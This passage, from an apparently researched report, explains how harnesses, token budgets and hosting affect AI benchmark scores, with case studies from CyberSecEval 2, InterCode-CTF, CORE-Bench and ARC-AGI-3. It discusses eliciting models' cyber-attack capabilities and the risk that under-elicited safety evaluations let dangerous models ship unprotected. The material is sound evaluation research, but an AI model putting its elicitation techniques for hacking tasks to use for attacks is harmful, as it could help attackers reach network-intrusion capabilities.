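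An evaluator can also run the same questions in more than one format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with ARC and HellaSwag. If one model's lead depends on the format, practice with that format is a likely explanation. Evaluators often can't get the probabilities that a cloze test needs from closed models, but they can still remove the answer options and have the models write their answers.

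Developers could also fine-tune their own models on data that the evaluator supplies, or let the evaluator fine-tune them. Benchmark makers can help by publishing practice questions along with the test, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. If a closed model can't be fine-tuned in either way, the evaluator should compare closed models as released and say so when reporting the result. Ranking a fine-tuned open model against a closed model that wasn't fine-tuned would create the unfairness that equal fine-tuning is supposed to remove.

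## Experiments that vary tools, computing budget and hosting

An evaluator can also keep the model's parameters fixed and vary the harness, the amount of text the model may process, and the company whose computers run it. These conditions matter most for *agents*, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, because one bad step can ruin the whole attempt.

### One task inside a harness

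Suppose an online shop's software charges for delivery twice when an order fills two parcels, and a model has to fix it. The grader will run a set of tests on the repaired code. A model that is quite capable of the repair could still fail at each of these stages:

1. The harness writes the first prompt, with the bug report, the rules and a description of the tools. If it leaves out where the code is, the model spends its first steps searching.
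2. The model asks to run the tests. It can only write the request, and the harness has to recognise it and run the command. If the model uses a format it learned from another harness, this one may reject the request or mistake it for a final answer.
3. The harness returns the result. If it shows only the start of a long log and the failed test is at the end, the model may think that everything passed.
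4. After dozens of steps, the history is too long for the model to read at once, so the harness cuts or summarises it. If the summary omits which file contains the bug, the model has to find it again.
5. The harness decides when the attempt is over and passes the code to the grader. It may stop the model just before it saves a correct repair, or collect the wrong files.

Each of these failures scores zero, just as if the model had never understood the bug. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, separated some of them by recording whether each run ended normally and whether it left something the grader could use. With the DeepAgents harness, runs that broke off early outnumbered runs that ended normally but left nothing usable by nearly ten to one. This suggests checking for timeouts and rejected tool calls before blaming the model or the final hand-over.

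### What a larger budget adds

In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study of how much the token budget affects scores. They ran three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT-5 models on five benchmarks. All six models used the same simple harness, which summarised the older history once it passed 130,000 tokens.

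The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition the harness reported whether each answer was right, and in the other it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition.

From these runs the researchers drew success curves:

success at budget t = attempts with a correct answer within t tokens / all attempts

(HealthBench, which gives partial marks, uses the average best score instead.) Suppose two of ten attempts succeed within 100,000 tokens, three more within a million, and one more at 8 million. The curve passes through 20%, 50% and 60%, and an evaluator who stopped every attempt at a million tokens would report 50%.

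These are the average gains from raising the usual budget to the study's limit:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
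| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The rows for the two software benchmarks show almost no gain because they start from the largest budgets in common use. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that other published tests stop at under a million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. So the tests with the largest budgets already captured most of the gain, while those with the smallest missed a lot of it.

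The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 points, and the gain varied widely between models.

On Humanity's Last Exam, some of the gain came from extra guesses, whereas ordinary tests accept one answer per attempt. The gain was 15.5 points when the models got feedback from the harness on whether they were right, and 8.3 points when they didn't. Even 8.3 is generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, including one the model later replaced. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. As with the hindsight scores in *The Capability Frontier*, the higher figure applies to someone who can recognise the correct answer.

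HealthBench is the only benchmark where all six models stopped improving within the usual budget. A budget about 600 times larger added almost nothing to their scores. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, the grader may have been unable to recognise better answers, or the harness may not have suited the task.

The harness stopped an attempt when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. According to the run records, at least 99.5% of the HealthBench attempts ended that way, so almost none used up the 10 million tokens. The flat curve therefore shows that the models soon ran out of new answers in this harness, but it can't show what they would do with 10 million tokens of useful work.

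Starting afresh did help. McFadyen and colleagues calculated how scores would have changed if they had split the same total budget across ten shorter attempts instead of using it on one long one. They set the HealthBench pass mark at the median score. The share of HealthBench tasks with at least one passing answer rose from 50% to 78%, and the share on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. These are hindsight scores too, so part of the rise is luck. FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro gained only about 3 points, since a short attempt at a long task often ends before the model has made much progress.

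### Tasks that need more than 10 million tokens

The largest budgets mattered most in cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier AISI results on 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find hidden text. All ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI reports that the models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, so a test with a lower cap would have shown no model solving them.

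AISI also runs The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier study of seven models, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator.

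That study found no plateau. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports diminishing returns and an eventual plateau in every release period it examined. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because AISI's curves rose by similar amounts each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, so each additional token already added less than the one before. With newer data, McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, did level off on The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been too weak to get further, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps.

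Extra tokens can also go to useless work. When Zhang and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.6-35B on software repairs in the Pi CLI harness, the most expensive 5% of runs used about 83% of all tokens. Failed attempts accounted for nearly all of the total. An evaluator who raises the token cap should therefore check whether the extra tokens improved the results.

### How an equal cap can hide a better model

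Suppose a benchmark has 50 short tasks that take about a million tokens each and 50 long ones that take about 20 million each. An old model and a new model can each solve 45 of the short tasks. The new model can also solve 30 of the long ones, but the old model can't solve any of them.

| Cap per task | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 45% | 45% |
| 30 million tokens | 45% | 75% |

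The models appear equal under the lower cap because it removed exactly the tasks that separate them. This happened even though the evaluator gave them the same budget.

AISI has evidence that real benchmarks work somewhat like this. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, its researchers compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed. Tasks that take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though this varied considerably between tasks. A fixed token budget therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first.

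The token budget had a large effect on AISI's own measurements. AISI describes each model by a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. For one recent model, the estimated horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The apparent trend of progress across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

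In March 2026, AISI reported that an assumption behind modest token budgets, that extra tokens help little, had begun to fail in cybersecurity around November 2025. Working with Irregular, a security company, it found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allowed. An evaluator who set a cap when extra tokens did little for any model might see no reason to revisit it.

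But a low cap doesn't always favour the older model. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to solve their first tasks at smaller budgets. On four of six benchmarks, they also used fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve. On tasks that both models can eventually do, a low cap might stop the older model but let the newer one finish, which would exaggerate the newer model's lead. Evaluators need results at several budgets to know which model a cap favours.

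Testers can have a good reason to keep a token cap low. AISI limited one series of tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare results over time, and said that this understated what the best models could do. Readers can allow for a cap they know about, but many sources don't report one. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of scores on the benchmarks they studied, including developers' announcements and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token limit.

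### Four models in four harnesses

To find out how much the harness matters, Zhang and colleagues tested four models in each of four general-purpose harnesses. They gave every combination the same tasks, permissions and budgets, but let each harness keep its own prompts and its own way of managing memory. These are the percentages solved on 45 software repairs from SWE-bench, averaged over four attempts at each:

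| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek beats MiniMax in Codex CLI but loses to it in OpenCode. With only 45 tasks, DeepSeek's lead of under 6 points in Codex CLI could easily be luck, though its 31-point deficit in OpenCode could not. Kimi and Qwen are a better example of a rank reversal, because Qwen leads Kimi by 16 points in Codex CLI and trails it by 27 in OpenCode.

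The harness made an even larger difference on ClawMark, a set of 100 multi-day, multimodal workflows. Kimi scored 70.4 out of 100 in OpenCode and 12.0 in Codex CLI. Qwen scored 61.2 in Codex CLI, so that harness did not fail with every model. Kimi would have placed 49 points behind Qwen in an evaluation that used only Codex CLI, but almost 7 points ahead in one that used only OpenCode.

All 400 of Kimi's ClawMark runs in Codex CLI ended normally and left something the grader could mark, so a check for technical errors would have found nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues looked for replies that had a planned action in the reasoning but no tool call or visible text. These occurred in 40.5% of runs in Pi CLI, where Kimi also scored about 12, and in 6.75% of runs in Codex CLI. They never occurred in the two harnesses where Kimi did well.

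This fault appeared only in the two low-scoring harnesses, but it left most of the 58-point difference unexplained. The affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others in the same harness, and even the attempts without the fault did very badly.

Changing the harness didn't always change scores much. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen scored between 26.1% and 28.7% with all four harnesses. On VitaBench, 400 tasks in which a model provides services over a conversation, Kimi scored between 40.3% and 44.4%. Almost every VitaBench run ended properly, which may be why the harness had less influence there, although DeepSeek's scores still varied by 11 points. Despite the ClawMark result, then, an evaluator can't assume that a low score comes from a bad harness, but can check by trying a second one.

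These results make it hard to choose a single fair harness. OpenCode had the best overall record for MiniMax and Kimi, and Codex CLI had the best for Qwen. Zhang and colleagues rated each harness by how close it came to a model's best observed score, counting only runs that ended properly. OpenCode came first, and stayed first when they left out any one model or benchmark, though the order of the others changed. OpenCode would be a sensible default for these models, but a new model could do as badly in it as Kimi did in Codex CLI.

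### How far two harnesses agree

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) measured agreement between harnesses on a larger collection of results. It analysed nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agent tests. The runs covered 54 models and 13 harnesses, with each reasoning setting counted as a separate model.

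The researchers treated the differences between results as a sum of several kinds of variation. They call their measure *inter-scaffold reliability*, and it estimates how well the ordering of models in one harness matches the ordering in another:

agreement = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + H + E/n)

M is the variation between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. T is the variation that comes from some models suiting some tasks better, and H is the variation that comes from some models suiting some harnesses better. E is the remaining variation, and n is the number of tasks. A harness that raises every model's performance equally doesn't change their order, so that effect doesn't appear in the formula.

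With many tasks, the terms divided by n are close to zero, so agreement is about M / (M + H). If M is 4 and H is 1, agreement is 0.8, and the two harnesses will give mostly the same ranking. If M is 1 and H is 4, agreement is 0.2, and the ranking in one harness is a poor predictor of the ranking in the other.

The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, where models carry out tasks on websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are imprecise because each benchmark had results from only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to moderate. The interval for CORE-Bench Hard runs from 0.631 to 0.947. The two intervals don't overlap, so agreement probably does differ between these benchmarks, but the second decimal place of each estimate is unreliable.

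A low figure also doesn't necessarily mean that the harness has a large effect. Agreement depends on M, which is small when the models are closely matched. The same harnesses could produce consistent rankings of a mixed group of weak and strong models but different rankings of five leading models. Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend estimating reliability again when the models change.

They also found that the leaderboards were more reliable for ranking particular combinations of a model and a harness than for ranking the models themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for the combinations and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models. Someone who wants to buy one of the tested combinations can therefore trust the order, but it's often unreliable for someone who plans to put the winning model into a different harness.

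Adding tasks would barely help the second person. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. New tasks don't reduce H, so the money would be better spent on a third or fourth harness.

Two harnesses with the same overall score can also succeed on different tasks. From the combined data, Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the match between task and harness than on the match between task and model. A safety evaluator checking whether a model can do a particular dangerous task therefore has another reason to try several harnesses, even if their average scores agree.

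### Can a harness help too much?

Besides holding a model back, a harness can do so much of the task that it hides differences between models. Suppose one harness finds the faulty file in the delivery task, suggests a few likely edits, tests each one, and discards any that fail. A weak model then only has to keep choosing edits until one passes, and it gets the same full marks as a strong model that could have found the bug unaided.

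Zhang and colleagues say that a harness with a lot of task-specific support may contribute part of the solution. The score then accurately measures the model and harness together, but it is poor evidence of how the models would compare without that support.

High scores can hide differences even if the harness doesn't solve anything itself. With OpenAI's memory features, for example, all of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning settings scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though their scores had differed widely with the standard harness. Harder tasks might have separated the settings again.

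A simpler harness does not always give a clearer comparison. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long histories, the four models in Zhang and colleagues' study scored between 8% and 24% in DeepAgents and between 36% and 87% in Codex CLI. The spread tripled in Codex CLI, probably because DeepAgents had hidden much of what all four models could do.

To compare what models can work out for themselves, an evaluator should avoid harnesses that supply the main steps of the solution. An evaluator testing whether a model could help an attacker should include any tools the attacker could build, because the damage would be the same whether the model or the tools supplied those steps.

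### The same model from different hosts

A model's score can depend on which company hosts it, even with the same prompt, harness and budget. Developers of open models publish the parameters, and many companies then host the models and charge for access. An analysis by Epoch AI treats access to the model as a source of error separate from the benchmark's setup. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the analysis marks two parts of the process, the harness and the hosting company, as having a high impact.

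Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, gives a clear example. It reproduces a chart by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, of 11 hosts running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Each host's model took the same 2025 mathematics competition 32 times. These are the median scores:

| Host | Median score |
|---|---|
| Eight hosts, including Cerebras, Azure and Groq | 93.3 |
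| Parasail | 90.0 |
| Google Vertex | 83.3 |
| Amazon | 80.0 |

An evaluator who used Amazon would have measured a score more than 13 points lower than on most other hosts. The runs were repeated, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and all the hosts faced the same problems, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap either.

Hosts can introduce such differences by storing the parameters less precisely to save memory, using the wrong chat template, ignoring the requested reasoning setting, or ending long replies early. The chart doesn't show which of these happened. But Groq and Azure had scored lower in an earlier version and had since risen to 93.3%, so at least some of the faults were in the hosting and could be fixed.

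Willison published his post in August 2025, the month OpenAI released the model. This timing fits Epoch AI's finding that hosts served the recent GLM-4.6 worse than the established Qwen3.

Hosting faults could also bias comparisons between open and closed models. The developer of a closed model usually hosts it and has a strong incentive to run it properly, while an evaluator may use whichever host is cheapest or most convenient for an open model. If the open model scores 80% and a closed rival 85%, a better host might put the open model ahead.

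This check takes little time and computing compared with testing another harness or a budget of 50 million tokens. An evaluator can run a small set of questions through several hosts, or run the model's published parameters on their own computers, and investigate any score that stands out. Hosts that agree could still all be wrong, because they may share the same faulty software, so it also helps to reproduce a score that the developer has published with its settings. Naming the host alongside the score lets others repeat the test and find faults that the evaluator missed.

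## Published benchmarks that were re-run with better elicitation

In each case below, someone published a benchmark score as a measure of what models could do, and someone else later got a much higher score on the same benchmark with better elicitation. These cases show the mistakes that weak elicitation causes in practice. They isolate the effect of elicitation less well than the controlled harness studies do, because a re-run often also changes the model, the number of attempts or the grading, in which case only part of the gain comes from elicitation.

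### Two hacking benchmarks from 2024

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In some of them, the model had to find a weakness in a short program and write an input that triggered it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best scores were 0.05 on the "buffer overflow" tests and 0.24 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests. Meta's researchers concluded that the models in their present state weren't likely to disrupt attack or defence.

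In the test, the model saw the program and had to give only the answer, with no reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought this was unrealistically hard, because people find such weaknesses by guessing, testing the guess and correcting it. Their harness, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, inspect and run the program, and check whether its answer worked. With it, the top scores rose to 1.00 and 0.76.

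Those scores also count the best of 20 attempts at each task. Glazunov and Brand gave Meta's original prompt 20 attempts too, so readers can separate the two changes. These are the scores of GPT-4 Turbo:

| Tests | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
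| The same, without an unintended easy solution | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflow, most of the rise came from the harness, which raised the score from 0.02 to 0.71 with a single attempt. On memory corruption, the harness added only 0.04 with one attempt, and the large gain appeared only when the model had both the harness and 20 attempts.

The headline rise from 0.24 to 0.76 has other causes too. Glazunov and Brand made the grading detect crashes more reliably, which doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt from 0.16 to 0.32. They also removed an unintended easy solution from some tasks, which lowered the 0.76 to 0.55. GPT-4 Turbo got the 0.76 but had scored 0.16 in Meta's study, so the 0.24 must belong to another model.

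Meta's test had also hidden a difference between models. With Meta's prompt and 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on buffer overflow and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20. In Naptime they scored 0.21 and 1.00. The improved test still left large elicitation gaps, which may explain some of this new difference. Glazunov and Brand had kept Meta's wording, which never told the model that it had to exploit a weakness, and the smaller models seemed to need that instruction. When they added one sentence, Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, and they expected the sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo in the same way. Doubling the limit from 16 steps per attempt to 32 also raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.60 to 0.76 on the original memory corruption tests.

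Meta's near-zero scores were poor evidence for its conclusion, since GPT-4 Turbo could get full marks on some of the same tests when given ordinary tools. The conclusion could still be right. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful effect on the daily work of security researchers.

Scores on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking exercises, rose similarly. In March 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 29% of the exercises, which suggested that models were weak at this kind of work. In September the developers of the EnIGMA agent reported 72% and credited a new kind of interactive tool. In December *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reported 95% using well-known prompting methods, ordinary tools and several attempts.

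These percentages cover different models and different tasks. DeepMind's is 24 of 81 tasks, EnIGMA's is 72 of 100, and Turtayev and colleagues' is 81 of 85. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, mostly because those tasks depended on internet resources that no longer worked. If all of EnIGMA's 72 successes were among the remaining 85 tasks, EnIGMA would score 85% on them, and the improvement over it would be about 11 points instead of 23.

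Their results for a single model, GPT-4o, better isolate the effect of elicitation. It solved 26 of the 85 tasks with the benchmark's original kind of agent and one attempt, and 43 with ten attempts. In the improved agent, GPT-4o had more tools and steps, made a plan, and wrote a thought before each command. It then solved 79 tasks in five attempts. Using a stronger model, o1-preview, for the planning added only two more.

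The figure of 79 is probably a little too high, because the researchers improved their agent over several weeks while watching its results on these same tasks. When they told the agent to answer without solving anything, it submitted nine correct answers, so the models may also have seen some of the tasks in training. But these problems could hardly explain 53 extra solutions by the same model.

Both benchmarks are now out of date. Willison notes that by September 2026, OpenAI was reporting scores for GPT-6 Astra on two newer security benchmarks: 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

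### CORE-Bench, where the leading model came last

In CORE-Bench Hard, a model gets the code behind a published scientific paper. It has to install the code's dependencies, run the code, and answer questions about the results. The benchmark is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the collection that Hardy and colleagues analysed. The leaderboard's team ran every model in the same harness, CORE-Agent, to make the scores comparable.

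In late November 2025 the team published a score of 42% for Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.5. The older Opus 4.1 held the record with 51%. A reader of the leaderboard would have concluded that the new model was no better at this work and that even the best model failed on about half of the papers.

Within days the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming harness. The team spent three days checking his results and published them in December as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. These are the percentages for four Claude models, before any correction to the grading:

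| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |

Opus 4.1 fell from first to last, and Opus 4.5 rose from third to first. Four of the six pairs of models changed order. By the gap formula, Opus 4.5's elicitation gap with CORE-Agent was at least 36 points.

The benchmark has only 45 tasks and each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of less than about 20 points could be luck. Opus 4.5's 36-point gain and its 36-point lead over Opus 4.1 in Claude Code are both too large to be luck. Opus 4.1's original 9-point lead over Opus 4.5 could be luck, since it was a difference of only four tasks.

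Opus 4.1's lead also depended on the reasoning setting. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists Opus 4.1 at 51% without the "high" setting and at no more than 42% with it. The 44% for Sonnet 4.5 and the 33% for Sonnet 4 come from runs on "high", so each figure in the CORE-Agent column is the model's better result. If every model had run on "high", Sonnet 4.5 would have come first, and Opus 4.1 would at best have tied with Opus 4.5. This makes Opus 4.1's fall from first to last weaker evidence than it looks. The solid finding is that Opus 4.5 looked much like the other three models with CORE-Agent but was well ahead of at least Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 with a better harness.

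Opus 4.5's gain in Claude Code didn't come from a bigger budget. By the leaderboard's calculation, that run cost $87, while the model's two runs that scored 42% cost $153 and $169.

The team was unsure of the cause and offered two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work especially well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had worked well for weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. The scores don't show which is right. Both 4.5 models gained a lot, which fits the first hypothesis, but the older Sonnet 4 also gained 13 points. If detailed instructions hinder strong models, Opus 4.1 should have improved without them, but it lost 9 points. However, the changes for the two older models are small enough to be due to chance, so they are weak evidence against either hypothesis.

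An evaluator could delete the detailed instructions from CORE-Agent and rerun Opus 4.5 to learn more. If the score rose to nearly 78%, the instructions were the problem, and a simpler shared harness might be enough. If it stayed near 42%, tuning would be a more likely explanation, and evaluators might need a different harness for each developer's models. The team acknowledged that its assumption that it could use one harness for every model might no longer hold, and began considering a search for harnesses that suit particular models.

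This reversal is compatible with the high agreement Hardy and colleagues found between harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard, because the leaderboard also includes models that solve only 4% of the tasks, and almost any harness would rank those models below these four.

The later rise from 78% to 95% came from corrections to the grading. The benchmark's creators had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range contained only that number, and the grader rejected answers that differed by a rounding error. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight such tasks as correct and removed a ninth task because its data was no longer online.

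About two thirds of the rise from 42% to 95% therefore came from the harness and one third from the grading. Only the harness's share is an elicitation gap. The team re-marked only Opus 4.5's answers, so comparing its 95% with the other models' scores would be unfair. The same faults may have lowered some of those scores.

The better harness did help expose the faulty grading. When the team created the benchmark, the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, and these faults hardly mattered. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code often found a correct method that the creators hadn't expected, and the grader marked it wrong.

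The team had planned to open a second set of papers for testing once an agent passed 80%. Scores of 42% and 78% were both below that threshold, so the team decided to open the set only after both corrections. The team also warns that papers outside the benchmark may be harder to reproduce, because it had chosen papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes and had asked about only some of their results.

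### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored 0.50% when ARC Prize released the benchmark's puzzle games in March 2026, though people could solve every game. In September, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% in its Standard harness together with a re-run in its Provider Adapter harness, where the model scored 99.9%.

The score measures how efficiently a model plays as well as how far it gets. For each level the model finishes, ARC Prize divides a typical human action count by the model's and squares the result, up to a cap. A model that needs 40 actions where people need 20 gets (20/40)² = 25% for that level. A harness that makes a model forget what it has learned can therefore lower its score even on levels it finishes.

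The Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning, so the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's memory features, which for Astra keep that reasoning and summarise long histories.

Little else differed between the two results. Astra's best scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap was almost the same on the highest setting, where Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter and 62.7% without it. ARC Prize doesn't average its scores over repeated runs, so each figure includes some luck, but luck can't explain the Provider Adapter's lead of at least 35 points on all six settings.

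ARC Prize has a good argument for the 62.7% figure. It wants a shared interface for comparisons, and it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through a minimal one, so deciding what to write down is part of the test. ARC Prize also worries that a harness can contain its builders' intelligence. In an early trial, researchers designed harnesses around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Success that depends so much on the particular game is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new one.

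The Provider Adapter isn't that kind of harness. When OpenAI published its higher scores for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make the comparison unequal, but considered this acceptable as long as ARC Prize and others clearly reported the settings and the cost.

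The argument for the 99.9% score is that the model was run as OpenAI intended. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and uses the same memory features in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product. The 99.9% run also cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the 62.7% run. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to find out which memory features matter. The study used another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four of the games, where the two harnesses gave scores 63 points apart. Lencevicius then tested versions between the two:

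| Old moves | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | Discarded | 0% |
| Summarised | No | Discarded | 43% |
| Summarised | Yes | Discarded | 86% |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Kept | 100% |

Summaries and notes together closed most of the gap, though the model never got its private reasoning back. If this is true of other models, ARC Prize could remove most of the handicap and still give every company's models the same harness. But the percentages are very uncertain, because each version was run only once on each game and the estimated contribution of the private reasoning depends on a single run.

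A larger experiment in the same study helps explain why dropping old moves hurts performance so much. A model had to use a fact it had seen early in a long task. With the full history, the model succeeded in all 200 attempts. When the harness dropped the older part, the model still succeeded every time if it could look the fact up again, but only 15 times in 200 if it couldn't, about what guessing would give. A model can't look up the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game either, so it has to spend actions working them out again.

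Astra's 99.9% is much less useful for comparing it with other models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in the same harness. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. That harness may help a model more than the Provider Adapter does, but the result suggests that much of the 70-point difference between 99.9% and 30.2% could come from the difference in harnesses.

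Even the Standard scores may not be entirely fair. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize ran OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features the Claude interface offered. Some models may also have had more practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. This would be expected if Anthropic had trained it on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't prove that.

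A safety evaluator, who needs to know what Astra can do, should still use the 99.9% score, because anyone with access to the model can turn on the same features. ARC Prize now plans to publish and label both kinds of score.

### The re-runs that nobody publishes

People usually re-run a benchmark only when they suspect the score is too low, and usually publish the result only when it is much higher. Suppose 100 teams each re-run a benchmark with a better harness. Ninety find no change and don't publish, while ten each gain 40 points and do. The average published gain is then 40 points, although the average across all 100 teams is only 4. We therefore can't use the large rises on these four benchmarks to estimate how big a typical elicitation gap is, or how often a first score is badly wrong.

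The few published elicitation attempts that failed to raise scores tend to appear alongside one that succeeded. Turtayev and colleagues mention that a more elaborate method, which explored several solutions in parallel, did no better than their simpler agent. Opus 4.1's lower score in Claude Code might have gone unnoticed if Opus 4.5 hadn't gained so much in the same harness.

ARC-AGI-3 has produced some separate reports of failed attempts at better elicitation, partly because it has public competitions. Lencevicius cites a competitor who added one component at a time to an existing harness and found that almost none helped. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes the organisation's own trial of a harness with memory and code tools, which scored only 5.2% on the public games.

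Selection can also happen within a single re-run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted in TNW, use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. Reporting only the best score inflates the result, because that score is probably high partly by chance, an effect known as the winner's curse.

Selection does less harm when a re-run is only meant to refute a claim that models can't do something. If the grading is sound and the model hasn't memorised the answers, a repeatable success refutes the claim, however many failures went unpublished. To estimate the usual size of the gap, researchers need to choose the models and harnesses in advance and report every combination, as in the controlled harness studies.

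## How safety evaluators guard against weak elicitation

Safety evaluators use test scores to decide which precautions a model needs. If a model does badly on tests of breaking into computer networks, its developer can argue that the model lacks this ability and needs no further safeguards. But if a poor harness caused the low score, the developer may release a dangerous model without protection. An attacker could then be the first to find a better harness, and if the developer has published the model's parameters, it can't take them back.

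Elicitation can also go too far. Suppose twenty engineers spend two months fine-tuning a model and building tools for it until it can plan an attack. If the developer keeps the parameters secure and doesn't offer fine-tuning, no real user could repeat this, and the result might delay the release of a harmless model.

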